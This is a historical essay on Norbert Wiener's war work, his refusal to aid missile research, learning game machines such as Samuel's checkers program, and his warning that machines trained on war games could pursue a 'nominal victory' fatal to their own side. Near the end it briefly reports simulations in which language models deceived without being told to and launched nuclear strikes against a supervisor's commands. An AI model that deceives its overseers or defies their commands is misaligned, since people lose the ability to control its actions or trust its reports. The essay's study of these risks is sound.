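# Norbert Wiener on push-button war and machines making military decisions

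## Wiener's war work and his refusal to help build missiles

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He spent two years of the Second World War trying to build a device that would aim anti-aircraft guns. In 1947 he publicly refused to help an engineer who was working on guided missiles. He later warned against letting machines that learn to play games decide when to fight a nuclear war.

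Wiener had been a child prodigy. His father, a professor of Slavic languages at Harvard, schooled him at home and enrolled him at Tufts at eleven. By eighteen he had a Harvard doctorate in mathematical logic. According to a review of one of his biographies in The New York Review of Books, he then did his best work during about thirty years of comparative obscurity, and was as comfortable with engineering problems as with pure mathematics.

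He and his colleagues chose the name "cybernetics", from the Greek for steersman, in the summer of 1947. Its central idea is feedback, which means using the results of an action so far to correct the action while it continues. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) gives the example of picking up a pencil. The eyes and the body's sense of its own position register how far the hand still has to go, and this information guides the rest of the movement without the person willing each muscle to contract. A ship's steering engine works on the same principle. If it corrects too abruptly, the rudder overshoots, then overshoots further the other way, and the swings keep growing until the mechanism breaks down.

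In the years after 1945, "push-button war" meant a war that a single command would start, fought with long-range missiles and nuclear weapons and over too quickly for anyone to reconsider. The weapons for it did not yet exist, but senior officers expected them. Scientific American's *Wanted* (1945) reported a forecast by General H. H. Arnold, head of the US Army Air Forces, that guided missiles might one day hit targets a mile square or less anywhere in the world.

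### The anti-aircraft predictor

In September 1940, while German bombers were attacking Britain, Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research. He took up the problem of aiming anti-aircraft guns. According to *The Ontology of the Enemy*, an interview with the historian Peter Galison (Najafi and Galison, 2003), a shell could take as long as 20 seconds to reach an aircraft. A gunner therefore had to aim where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived. The simplest method was to assume the aircraft would keep flying straight, but pilots swerved when they were under fire.

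Wiener thought the swerving was partly predictable because the pilot's choices are limited. If he turned too sharply, he would black out or the aircraft would break up. His controls change only the acceleration, which takes time to affect the aircraft's speed and then its position. Under the strain of combat, he is also likely to fall back on manoeuvres he has practised. The aircraft's track over the last few seconds therefore helps predict the next few, even when it is crooked.

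From December 1940 Wiener worked on predicting the paths of aircraft with the engineer Julian Bigelow, under contract to the National Defense Research Committee, the government's weapons research body. Mindell (1996) traces the project through the committee's files in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of control engineering between the world wars and during the second. The first design tracked smooth curves very well but oscillated violently whenever the path had a corner. Every gain in accuracy on smooth paths made the device more sensitive to rough ones. Wiener and Bigelow concluded that the best predictor depends on the statistics of how aircraft actually fly, and they started again on that basis.

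In the second design, radar or a human tracker was meant to follow the aircraft and feed its successive positions into the machine. The machine would calculate how strongly the aircraft's position at one moment correlated with its position a given interval earlier. It would use these correlations to forecast the next position as a weighted sum of past positions, with weights chosen to minimize the average squared error. The gun would point at the forecast position while the machine compared its earlier forecasts with the aircraft's actual path and adjusted.

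Leaving tracking errors aside, let f(t) be the aircraft's position along one axis at time t, and let a be the flight time of the shell. The forecast of f(t + a) is the integral of K(s) f(t − s) over all s ≥ 0, where K(s) is the weight on the position s seconds ago. Let φ(s) be the average product of two positions s seconds apart. The mean square error is smallest when φ(a + s) equals the integral of K(u) φ(s − u) over all u ≥ 0, for every s ≥ 0. φ is all the designer needs to know about the pilot. Wiener was proud of this step because it turned a piece of engineering design from an art into a minimisation problem with a definite answer.

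The machine started each run with no data, so its statistics described only one pilot on that run. Najafi and Galison report that statistics from one pilot worked poorly for predicting another.

In July 1942 four of the committee's fire-control specialists attended a demonstration of Wiener's machine. One of them, George Stibitz, operated it and said it felt like having his mind read. Warren Weaver, who headed the section, wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle". It proved useless for the war. The mathematics assumed a very long record of an aircraft's past flight, but gunners had only a few seconds of it, and the circuits were large and complicated. The machine also minimised squared error, which only partly matched what the gunners wanted. A shell that bursts more than about ten metres from the aircraft is worthless whether it misses by twenty metres or two hundred,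 but squared error penalises the larger miss far more.

On recorded flights, Wiener's predictor did only slightly better than a far simpler design by Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories. Wiener protested that two recorded courses were too few for a fair comparison, but the committee ended the project in January 1943. The army used a Bell Laboratories system, and Wiener's predictor was never used in combat. However, the theory behind it became a foundation of post-war work on filtering and control.

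The project led Wiener to describe the gunner and the pilot, like the machines they operated, as devices that correct their course by feedback. The gun-pointer on the ground was part of the fire-control system and had delays and errors of his own, so a designer had to include him in the equations along with the motors. The designer knew the enemy pilot only through the movements of his aircraft, and the forecast was the same whether a wobble came from the pilot, the airframe or the wind. Wiener and Bigelow then asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether people ever fail in the way an over-corrected rudder does. He answered at once that patients with injuries to the cerebellum can overshoot when they reach for an object and go into uncontrollable oscillation.

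The MIT engineer Harold Hazen saw the gunner this way before Wiener did. In a letter of May 1941, quoted by Mindell, Hazen urged the committee to study the human being "as a servo", meaning a self-correcting mechanism, and psychologists were soon doing so under contract. Wiener's contribution was to extend the idea beyond gunnery into a general science and to make it public.

### "A Scientist Rebels"

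The January 1947 issue of the *Atlantic Monthly* printed a letter from Wiener to a research scientist at a large aircraft company. *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (Triclot, 2006) identifies the company as Boeing. The scientist was working on controlled missiles and wanted a copy of the 1942 report that Wiener had written for the National Defense Research Committee on prediction theory, the mathematical core of his anti-aircraft work.

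Wiener (1947), in *A Scientist Rebels*, first tells the engineer that the report is government property and that he can ask the government for it, then explains why he won't supply it himself. Scholars customarily give information to anyone who seriously asks, but Wiener argues that the custom needs limits because Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed that giving information is "not a necessarily innocent act". He rejects the military's limits because keeping scientists apart from one another in peacetime would leave them with no responsibility for their work and would eventually kill science. He concludes that the scientist must judge for himself what to disclose. Wiener admits that this makes him the censor of his own ideas and may look arbitrary, but he will not accept a censorship in which he has no part.

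Wiener argues that the scientists who built the atomic bomb ended up giving unlimited power to the people they were least inclined to trust with it. He believes that, as the world stands, spreading knowledge of a weapon makes its use practically certain. In his view, guided missiles can only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and do nothing to protect civilians at home. He does not want to take part in bombing or poisoning defenceless people, so he holds himself responsible for whom he shares his knowledge with. He does not expect to publish any future work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

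The letter's argument is entirely about who receives knowledge of weapons. In it, Wiener distrusts officers and officials and does not mention decision-making machines. He warned about game-playing machines later, for different reasons.

The letter did almost nothing to keep the report from a missile builder, and Wiener knew it. He concedes that the engineer can get the material with enough effort, so he is refusing only "pro forma", and says he is glad of the chance to raise the moral issue. By November 1947 the report was about to be reprinted, as he noted in the introduction to *Cybernetics*. It came out as an ordinary book in 1949.

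Some of Wiener's premises were too strong. Self-guided torpedoes, which Najafi and Galison mention among the feedback devices of the period, attack ships. By the mid-1950s the US Army was placing Nike guided missiles around American cities to shoot down bombers, giving civilians the protection that Wiener had ruled out. His argument applies better to the long-range missile of General Arnold's forecast, because a weapon accurate to a square mile and carrying an atomic warhead is a weapon against cities. His claim that a known weapon is practically certain to be used has proved only partly right. Guided missiles have been used in many wars since, but no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, although several have learned to make them.

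The *Atlantic*'s editor introduced the letter as a protest against "indiscriminate rearmament", but overall the United States was disarming fast. Stever (2002), in *In War and Peace*, the memoir of an engineer who worked on missiles, gives US defence spending as $81.5 billion in 1945 and $13.1 billion in 1947. Missile development continued through the cuts, and the request Wiener refused concerned missiles.

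### Critics and second thoughts

The letter made Wiener famous again at fifty-two. One of the more searching replies was *Pure Science* (Fenwick, 1947), a two-part article in the Trotskyist weekly *Labor Action*. Fenwick called Wiener honest and courageous but argued that a scientist who holds back results that might help a weapon must hold back everything, since nobody can tell in advance what will turn out to be useful. Fenwick also asked how anyone could condemn the killing of civilians by missile and condone it by area bombing, and why it should be moral to kill a conscript but immoral to kill the civilian he had been. Finally, Fenwick found it odd to blame the military for perverting scientists' discoveries, since scientists, Einstein among them, had pressed the atomic bomb on a government slow to see its uses.

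The last objection is partly wrong, because Wiener's letter does say that scientists handed the power over. The objection about area bombing is stronger than Fenwick could have known. Mindell found in Wiener's papers that Wiener had himself suggested ways of fire-bombing forests and grain crops during the war, and his wartime writings contain none of the criticism that he published after Hiroshima. His change of mind was real but recent, and the letter does not say what he now considered acceptable in conventional war.

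Fenwick's first objection is the most damaging. Prediction theory applies to any series of measurements over time, from economic figures to radio signals, so Wiener could not publish it for economists and keep it from Boeing. He came close to granting this within the year. In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, dated November 1947, he writes that the founders of the new science are in a moral position that is "not very comfortable". They can only hand their work over to the world as it is, "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". They cannot suppress it, because the ideas belong to the age and others will reach them, and suppression would leave the field to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. In his view, all they can do is make sure that a large public understands where the work is heading, and keep their own research to subjects such as physiology, far from war and exploitation.

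Some of Wiener's colleagues hoped that the better understanding of society cybernetics offered would outweigh its contribution to the concentration of power. Wiener wrote in 1947 that this was "a very slight hope" and that power, by the very conditions of its existence, is always concentrated "in the hands of the most unscrupulous".

In his January letter Wiener had proposed withholding information, but by November he wanted to publicise it. *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (Technology and Society, 2017) quotes his 1956 autobiography, where he described deciding to turn from the greatest secrecy to the greatest publicity. He still stood by his refusal, and returned to it in 1948 in "A Rebellious Scientist after Two Years", published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Triclot counts that article among the many in which Wiener opposed the arms race up to the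 Korean War. Wiener also turned down research grants from the Defense Department, which somewhat damaged his standing in the field he had founded. But Mindell notes that he consulted occasionally for the military into the early 1950s, as his initial bitterness about the bomb wore off.

In the autobiography, Wiener also explained most plainly what was new about atomic war. He wrote that, for the first time, a few thousand people could threaten millions with absolute destruction while running no very specific immediate risk themselves.

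## How a machine learns a game, and why Wiener connected games with war

Wiener's warnings about decision-making machines grew out of a chess-playing machine he had sketched in *Cybernetics*. He returned to the sketch in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950), a book for general readers, and put chess machines in a class with "some very sinister possibilities". The quotation is from the revised 1954 edition, which the historian Steve Heims, introducing a later reprint, found less political and less blunt than the original.

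### From chess to war

A machine that plays legal but bad chess is easy to build, but one that plays perfectly by working through the whole game was out of reach because the number of possible continuations multiplies with every move. Wiener proposed a machine between these two extremes. It would examine every possibility for two moves ahead, score the resulting positions by a fairly simple rule, and make the move that led to the best position it could secure. The computers of the time could do this within the time allowed for one move, but looking a third move ahead would have taken enormously longer.

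Claude Shannon, the Bell Telephone Laboratories mathematician who founded information theory, had a better design. His scoring rule counted control of the board and the protection pieces gave one another, as well as the number of pieces. If the position after two moves was unsettled, with a king in check or an important piece about to be captured, the machine would look a move or two further. A little randomness in the scoring would stop an opponent from repeatedly beating it with the same sequence of moves. Wiener accepted Shannon's guess that such a machine would play at a high amateur level, and possibly master level.

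Shannon also suggested that a chess machine might be the first step towards one that evaluates military situations and finds the best move at each stage. Wiener called this "a most imminent and dangerous contingency" because of the impression that the theory of games had made in Washington. In that theory, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern analyse conflicts in which each side picks its strategy assuming that the other will also pick its best one. Wiener wrote that government agencies were bent on using the theory for military purposes, and that the Russians had probably refined it by allowing for an opponent's fatigue. He named no agency, and his only evidence for the Russian work was "rather in deed than in words".

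The comparison between chess and war depends on scoring. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener held that a game-playing machine can take over any activity that has a clear, objective test of success. Chess has one, since even a child who doesn't know how to win can tell who has won. Wiener contrasted it with the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs that keep unrolling and the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules. Nobody can learn to play it well, because winning has no meaning in it. Wiener thought planners could turn war into a game with definite rules, and had perhaps already begun, though the score of such a game might not match what a country wants from a war.

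### Dubarle's governing machine

Father Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948 and extended the comparison with games from war to government. He imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. It would collect data on, for example, production and the market, combine them with average human psychology, and work out how a situation was most likely to develop. Dubarle cited the anti-aircraft predictor as evidence that such forecasts were possible, and the chess machine as evidence that a machine could find the most favourable decision. The predictor supported his case less than he supposed, because statistics from one pilot had worked poorly for predicting another.

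Dubarle wrote that a state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every contest and could beat all the others by offering them a choice between immediate ruin and planned co-operation. He did not expect this soon, since the rules in human affairs are incomplete and change with time, partly because the players react to each result. He pointed to the failure of the Gallup Poll in the 1948 American election. He thought prediction could become stable only if most people were ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit them, or if they willingly handed their decisions to a few. He feared a world state beside which Hobbes's Leviathan, the all-powerful sovereign of seventeenth-century political theory, was "nothing but a pleasant joke".

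Wiener quoted the review at length, but he thought the danger lay in the people who would own the machine. He considered a governing machine far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, but a group of people could use it to tighten their hold over everyone else. Political leaders could also adopt methods as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. He thought something like this was already happening on both sides of the Cold War, where machine-like groups of men made policy by a mechanical technique. He considered an army or a corporation that uses its members as cogs to be a machine made of flesh and blood.

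This answer uses the word "machine" so broadly that the danger is no longer specific to computers, since staff officers can apply a bad theory of war with pencil and paper. A computer adds something new if it can arrive at a policy that none of the staff devised, and the clearest way for it to do that is by learning.

### Samuel's checkers program

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener thought it was still too early for a chess machine that learned, but that one was probably not far off. Arthur Samuel of IBM completed a learning program for the simpler game of checkers (draughts) in 1955 and demonstrated it on television in February 1956.

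Wiener gives his fullest explanation of the principle in *God and Golem*. The machine gives each legal move a number, the figure of merit, and plays the move with the highest. Suppose the number depends on three features of the position after the move: command of the board (c), mobility (m) and number of pieces (p). The figure of merit is then

M = w₁c + w₂m + w₃p,

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each feature counts. Wiener mentions two possible sets of weights, 9:4:4 and 10:3:2. Let move X have the features (3, 1, 0) and move Y the features (2, 2, 2).

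| Weights | Move X | Move Y | Machine plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:4:4 | 27 + 4 + 0 = 31 | 18 + 8 + 8 = 34 | Y |
| 10:3:2 | 30 + 3 + 0 = 33 | 20 + 6 + 4 = 30 | X |

The board and the rules are the same in both rows, and a modest change of weights reverses the choice.

A machine with fixed weights has a rigid style, and a trick that beats it once will always beat it. In Wiener's account, a learning machine stops from time to time to review its past games. It finds the weighting that would have given high scores to positions typical of won games and low scores to those typical of lost ones, then plays on with that weighting. The way it evaluates positions therefore keeps changing as it plays more games.

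*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a more complex program. It usually looked at least three moves ahead, and as many as twenty when captures were pending. It scored the positions it reached by sixteen weighted features, drawn from a list of thirty-eight, plus a separate count of pieces. It adjusted the weights during the game. At each turn, it calculated a new score by looking ahead from the current board, then compared it with the score it had given the board at its previous turn. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had raised the old score and less to those that had lowered it. If the new score was lower, it did the reverse. The program replaced features that repeatedly proved unimportant with others from the list.

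Wins and losses mattered only when the program played against a second version of itself, whose weights stayed fixed during each game. If the learning version won, the fixed version copied its weights. After three losses, the program usually set the learning version's largest weight to zero to move it away from weights that weren't working.

Wiener was therefore right that the program changed its weights, but he misdescribed what drove the changes. The program mostly corrected its earlier scores using its own later ones. This process can make the scores consistent without making the program play well. Samuel noted that the program might have settled on counting the squares of the checkerboard, a number that never changes. He prevented this by setting one term himself, which learning could not alter, so that the program always treated a lead in pieces as good. If he had reversed the sign of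 that term, the program would have played "give-away" checkers and become better at losing its pieces with practice.

Wiener had made a similar point about chess. He distinguished a machine's preferences, which learning can change, from its constraints, which learning cannot change. If the designer did not build in the rules of chess as constraints, a learning machine might start doing a totally different task without warning. He also remarked that badly chosen opponents could ruin a learning machine, as the wrong riders ruin a horse. Samuel ran into a mild form of this problem when bad play by opponents frequently fooled his program, and he had to make it adjust less when its position turned out better than it had calculated.

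Samuel reports that the program could learn to play better than its author in "8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time". Wiener did not exaggerate this speed. He gives 10 to 20 hours in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) and "a day or so" in *God and Golem*, where he adds that Samuel was no expert and could beat the program again after a little instruction and practice. But during the program's first 28 test games, some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable". By the end it was approaching the level of "a better-than-average player", though it had still not learned to win one standard ending with two kings against one.

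The program's reputation soon exceeded its skill. In 1962 it won a game against a human player, Robert Nealey. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Samuel's work left the false impression that checkers was solved, and researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years. In an epilogue to *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1983) conceded that a later scheme had not lived up to his hopes. Even players below master strength found its limitations and led it into lines where it played very badly. Wiener had been too optimistic in suggesting that a little more work on the endgame might bring the program close to master level. But his argument about control requires only that the program beat the man who wrote it for a time.

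### Perfect play and real commanders

Von Neumann's theory had alarmed Wiener as a basis for war planning, but by 1960 he thought it a poor description of how game-playing machines work. In the theory, each player makes the best possible move, assuming the opponent will do the same, until the end of the game. People can play this way in tic-tac-toe. Von Neumann had shown that perfect play would give chess a fixed result too, but nobody could calculate it. Wiener argued that chess, checkers, war and business are interesting because they have no complete theory. Players have to rely on partial judgements, which the checkers program made using its weights.

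Wiener also doubted that perfect play was the right policy against imperfect opponents. Nelson knew from earlier battles that the continental navies were less experienced than the British, so he took risks. Wiener wrote that if Nelson had assumed his enemy would use the best possible strategy, he would have condemned himself to a long, indecisive and possibly losing conflict. Napoleon likewise exploited the rigidity of the Austrian general Wurmser in Italy. A good commander or chess player studies his opponent's record, and must also judge how far back it remains useful.

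Wiener overstated the contrast between the theory and the machines. When Samuel's program looked ahead, it assumed that the opponent would choose the reply that was worst for the machine. Von Neumann's theory makes the same assumption, but the program looked only a few moves ahead and then used its learned weights to evaluate the positions it had reached. Wiener also left out the case for caution. In a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, a perfect strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. A strategy fitted to an enemy's known weaknesses can win more, but it can fail badly if the enemy has improved since the last battle or has been hiding his strength.

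### Whether a machine can outdo its designer

Wiener first gave the 1960 paper as a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which can make them dangerous as well as effective. He was attacking the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and must therefore always remain subject to its maker. His evidence was Samuel's checkers program, whose opponents found it original in both its tactics and the way it weighted its strategy. In *God and Golem* he adds that Samuel would have had no difficulty defeating the program if he had foreseen all its new habits.

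Ten years earlier Wiener had been less sure how independent machines could become. In 1949 *The New York Times* asked him to write about "what the ultimate machine age is likely to be". According to Pessimists Archive, a newsletter on past fears of technology, the editor turned down two drafts and then proposed combining them, but Wiener declined because it would take too much co-ordination. The essay stayed unpublished until Markoff (2013) brought it to light. In it Wiener warned that machines would do what people ask, "not what we ought to ask them to do". He also wrote that any independence people give a learning machine could let it defy their wishes.

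Wiener kept the second warning in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where he wrote that a learning machine "will in no way be obliged" to decide as people would have decided. But he ruled out a takeover by the governing machine in that book. He also advised readers not to take too seriously the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who had imagined machines conquering mankind. In 1952 he was calmer still. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes him as writing that the dangers of the machine were merely those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". By 1960 Wiener thought that the catastrophe Butler foresaw "comes nearer and nearer" as machines grow more capable, although he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. He had held from the start that a learning machine might not do as people wished, but by 1960 he thought the danger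 was nearer and had a working program to point to.

Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960 that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he wrote, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in". In the extract reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argues that a machine's apparent intentions are those of its programmer, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He says that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

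Much of this does not contradict Wiener. He told stories about genies because the magic in them is literal-minded, and a machine that does exactly what its programmer specified fits those stories well. His argument from the checkers program requires the program to do things its author did not foresee, but not to have a will. Samuel's "subsidiary" intentions allow for that. Samuel wrote the rule for changing the weights without knowing what weights would result. In his paper he calls them "unknown and unspecified" at the outset, and at least twenty different features held the largest weight at some point during the first 28 games. In the example with moves X and Y, a programmer who knew the rule perfectly would still have to work through the machine's past games to find out which move it would play.

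Others had seen this by 1950. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing argued that people believe machines cannot surprise us because they falsely assume that a mind that grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. Shannon wrote in *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (Scientific American, 1950) that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer", and added that a designer who was annoyed enough could easily weaken its play.

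Shannon's joke bears on the main disagreement between Wiener and Samuel. Samuel thought a machine whose every rule came from a programmer was still carrying out the programmer's intentions. Wiener thought people control a machine only if they also understand what it is doing in time to intervene.

Samuel's objection does weaken another of Wiener's arguments. Wiener compared capable machines to the clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters, because complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. But a slave already has his own purposes when he is bought, whereas the checkers program had only the purpose Samuel gave it, which stayed the same as its play improved. Its games are good evidence that a machine can do things its maker did not foresee, but they provide no evidence that it will acquire its own aims.

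### Samuel's verdict and later game-playing machines

Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In his 1981 comment he wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and that his fears had proved "largely unjustified" because the computer had contributed so much to human progress. Computers did contribute to progress, but that does not show whether Wiener was wrong to warn against letting machines decide on nuclear war. Samuel also granted that Wiener's calm in 1952 had rested partly on a mistake, because Wiener had believed that computers would always be severely limited compared with the brain and had not foreseen chips with a million circuit elements on a square centimetre.

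For decades, learning contributed less to machine play than Wiener expected. His chess-playing friends had predicted master-level machines within 10 to 25 years, and Bell Laboratories' machine Belle reached that level in 1983, but it did so by fast search. Samuel observed in his epilogue that the better chess programs still relied almost entirely on speed. IBM's Deep Blue also relied mainly on search when it beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In checkers, the University of St Andrews' *A Checkered History* lists Jonathan Schaeffer's program Chinook as the man-machine world champion in the 1990s. In 2007, Schaeffer's group proved that perfect play in checkers ends in a draw.

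Learning became central to game-playing programs with Go, which Wiener had said would continue to challenge engineers after chess. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor AlphaZero (2017) started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go and reached superhuman strength at all three within a day of playing against itself. It also developed its own ways of evaluating a position, which Samuel had found no satisfactory way to make his program do. Unlike Samuel, who needed only a little practice to beat his program again, AlphaZero's designers could not beat theirs with any amount of practice.

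## How a war-playing machine could win on points and destroy its own side

Samuel's program could learn checkers because losing a game did no damage and the program could start another at once. Nobody can practise nuclear war that way. In 1960 Wiener thought it "quite in the cards" that learning machines would help decide when to push the button, and he asked what they could learn from. He also thought simpler machines that did not learn were probably already in use in the field, though he gave no example.

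### Learning from war games

A learning machine needs a long record of past games, and Wiener argued that real nuclear wars could not supply one. Fighting enough of them to train the machine would probably wipe out humanity, and weapons change so fast that the lessons would be out of date by the time anyone had collected them. The designers would therefore have to train the machine on war games, as staff officers already do in their own training.

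A war game needs a rule for deciding who has won, and the machine learns to satisfy that rule. Wiener thought that if the rule does not match what the country wants, the machine would quite likely find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" under the rule but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival.

The historian Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, summarises this as a warning that such machines would probably do anything for a nominal victory, even sacrifice human survival. Wiener's claim was narrower, because he wrote about a nation's survival, and only where the rules of the game differ from the country's wishes.

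Wiener makes the same argument in the ninth chapter of the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*. He writes that a war game is the only experience of nuclear war that is not immediately catastrophic, so the game must be scored by the values people would hold about the outcome of a real war. He adds that people have "prejudices and emotional compromises" that let them call destruction victory, and that nobody can expect a machine to share them. After a ruinous war, a government can quietly change what it means by winning, but the machine still uses the definition it started with.

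In *God and Golem*, Wiener adds that the game may misrepresent the war. Armies' war games have always lagged behind real warfare, but in the past there were veterans who had fought under fairly similar conditions and could see where the games were wrong. Atomic warfare has no such experts, because there has never been a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. Planners can only guess at the hunger, disease and demoralisation that would follow. Wiener thought this incidental destruction might well be greater than the deaths from the explosions and immediate fallout.

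Wiener expected the guesses about damage to be biased. Planners who predict the least damage can pass for the most patriotic. If nuclear war is self-destructive, the army and navy lose much of their purpose, and missile companies lose an ideal market, in which each product can be used only once. He also thought the clergy would miss the enthusiasm of a crusade. He expected many of these people to forget the consequences when the time came to program the game.

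Wiener argues here only from motive, and names no officer, company or war game that had understated the damage. Some institutions, such as a service that wants money for shelters or missile defence, benefit instead from high estimates of what an enemy attack would do. Wiener also gives little evidence that anyone was building such a machine, writing only that he knew nothing to contradict the assumption that Russia or the United States was toying with the idea.

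### A worked example

In a hypothetical war game, a machine gets 90 points for destroying enemy targets and loses 40 for the weapons lost, so a strike scores 50 and holding fire scores 0. The machine strikes, even though the enemy's retaliation would kill 60 million people on its own side, because the score doesn't include those deaths.

Suppose the designers now add a penalty of p points for every million of their own dead. If the game forecasts D million deaths, the strike scores

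S = 90 − 40 − pD,

and the machine strikes whenever pD is less than 50.

| Penalty per million dead | Deaths forecast | Score of the strike | Machine's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 million | 50 | Strike |
| 2 | 60 million | 50 − 120 = −70 | Hold fire |
| 0.5 | 60 million | 50 − 30 = 20 | Strike |
| 2 | 20 million | 50 − 40 = 10 | Strike |

Wiener grants that it helps to include the survival of one's own population in the score. In *God and Golem* he writes that the machine will pursue victory at any cost, including the destruction of the country it serves, unless its programmers have made survival part of what counts as winning. In the example, a penalty of 2 with an accurate forecast is enough to stop the strike.

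But the machine also strikes in two cases where the designers did include survival. In the first, the penalty of 0.5 points per million deaths is too low. It would have to be above about 0.83 to prevent the strike at 60 million deaths, and the designers cannot learn that threshold from the game. In the second, the penalty is high enough, but the forecast of 20 million deaths is too low, which is the mistake Wiener expected institutions to make. The formula also has no term for a harm that nobody foresaw, such as a famine two years later.

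A stronger version of the objection would make survival an absolute condition, so that no number of points could justify a strike that kills more than, say, a million of one's own people. This removes the problem of choosing p, but the machine still depends on the forecast. It also needs a rule for uncertainty, because in a real crisis even holding fire carries some chance of a devastating attack. If the designers forbid every option that carries any risk to the population, the machine may have no permitted move. But if they allow risks below a certain probability, they are again deciding how much danger a military gain is worth.

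The example also shows a limit of Wiener's argument. An incomplete score leads to disaster only when the policy that earns the most points is also ruinous. If the score had deducted 100 points instead of 40 for the weapons lost in the attack, the machine would have held fire, even though the score still left out survival. The omission is dangerous in nuclear war because the same strike that earns points also provokes deadly retaliation. In many other tasks, a similar omission would do little harm.

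Wiener thought people had escaped the consequences of omissions in their stated purposes in the past because their tools were too weak to carry those purposes out fully. Someone pursuing a goal in person can look a short way ahead, act, and look again, but the designer of an automatic machine has to foresee every step. He concluded that engineers would have to get better at stating human purposes as they got better at achieving them.

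### "The Monkey's Paw"

Wiener's favourite illustration was "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs. A sergeant-major back from India shows a working family a dried monkey's paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. The first owner's last wish was for death. The father of the family takes the paw and wishes for £200. Soon afterwards an official from his son's factory comes to say that the son has died in the machinery. The company admits no responsibility but offers the parents £200. They wish for their son to come back, hear a knock in the night, and use the third wish to send the ghost away.

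Wiener concluded from the story that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". The father did not say that he wanted the money only if his son lived, because any sane listener would have assumed it. Wiener expected learning machines to be as literal as the paw. A war planner who asks a machine for victory without specifying that his own side must survive makes the same mistake as the father.

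The paw is too cruel to be a good comparison for a machine, though. A holy man had enchanted it to prove the folly of defying fate, and it brought the family £200 in one of the worst possible ways. A machine with a badly chosen scoring rule has no preference for harm and takes a harmful route only if that route scores highest. Wiener also counted the *Arabian Nights* tale of the fisherman and the genie among his stories of literal-minded magic, but that genie has a purpose of his own, since he has vowed to kill whoever frees him. The bottle factory in the 1960 paper is a better comparison. Its owner programs it for maximum productivity, and it keeps filling his warehouses with bottles he cannot sell, which bankrupts him.

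### The purpose put into the machine

The 1960 paper draws the lesson of these stories in what is now its best-known sentence. Wiener describes a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to step in before it is over. Anyone who uses such a machine, he writes, must make sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they truly want, rather than "a colorful imitation of it".

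The sentence requires certainty about the purpose only where people cannot interrupt the machine, so they can be safe either by getting the purpose right or by keeping the ability to step in. An automatic nuclear strike clearly meets this condition, but a program that recommends films does not, since its owner can look at the results and change it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has done much to revive the sentence. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016) open *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with a shortened version that keeps the "if" but cuts the words about speed and missing information. They treat it as one of the earliest explanations of what goes wrong when a powerful system has an incorrect objective. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell compares the problem to that of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that this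 included his food.

Wiener wanted people to think harder about what they ask for, but Russell doubts that anyone can write down a complete purpose in advance. He therefore proposes machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. This is attractive because designers can know that something matters and still give it the wrong weight, as those in the worked example did with survival.

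Wiener's argument lacks two ideas that are central to present arguments about AI risk. One is that a machine might deceive the people in charge of it. The machine in the war game hides nothing, and anyone who checked its calculations would see why it strikes. The other is that a machine might seek power as a means to some other end. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that systems with almost any goal would have reason to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help to reach the goal. Wiener's war machine does neither, and it could destroy its own side with only a badly chosen scoring rule and control of the weapons.

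Deception has since appeared in experiments. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises simulations in which language models deceived without being told to, and even launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. A complete score would not be enough to prevent this, because a machine that disobeys a direct command may not follow the score either.

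### Language models in simulated crises

Nobody can test Wiener's prediction directly without giving a machine real weapons. The nearest experiments put language models in charge of imaginary countries. They test the prediction only indirectly, because the models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, a source of training Wiener did not consider, rather than by winning war games. Most were then trained further to be helpful and less harmful. The experiments can show what happens when a capable system is told to win but given an incomplete account of the losses that winning would bring.

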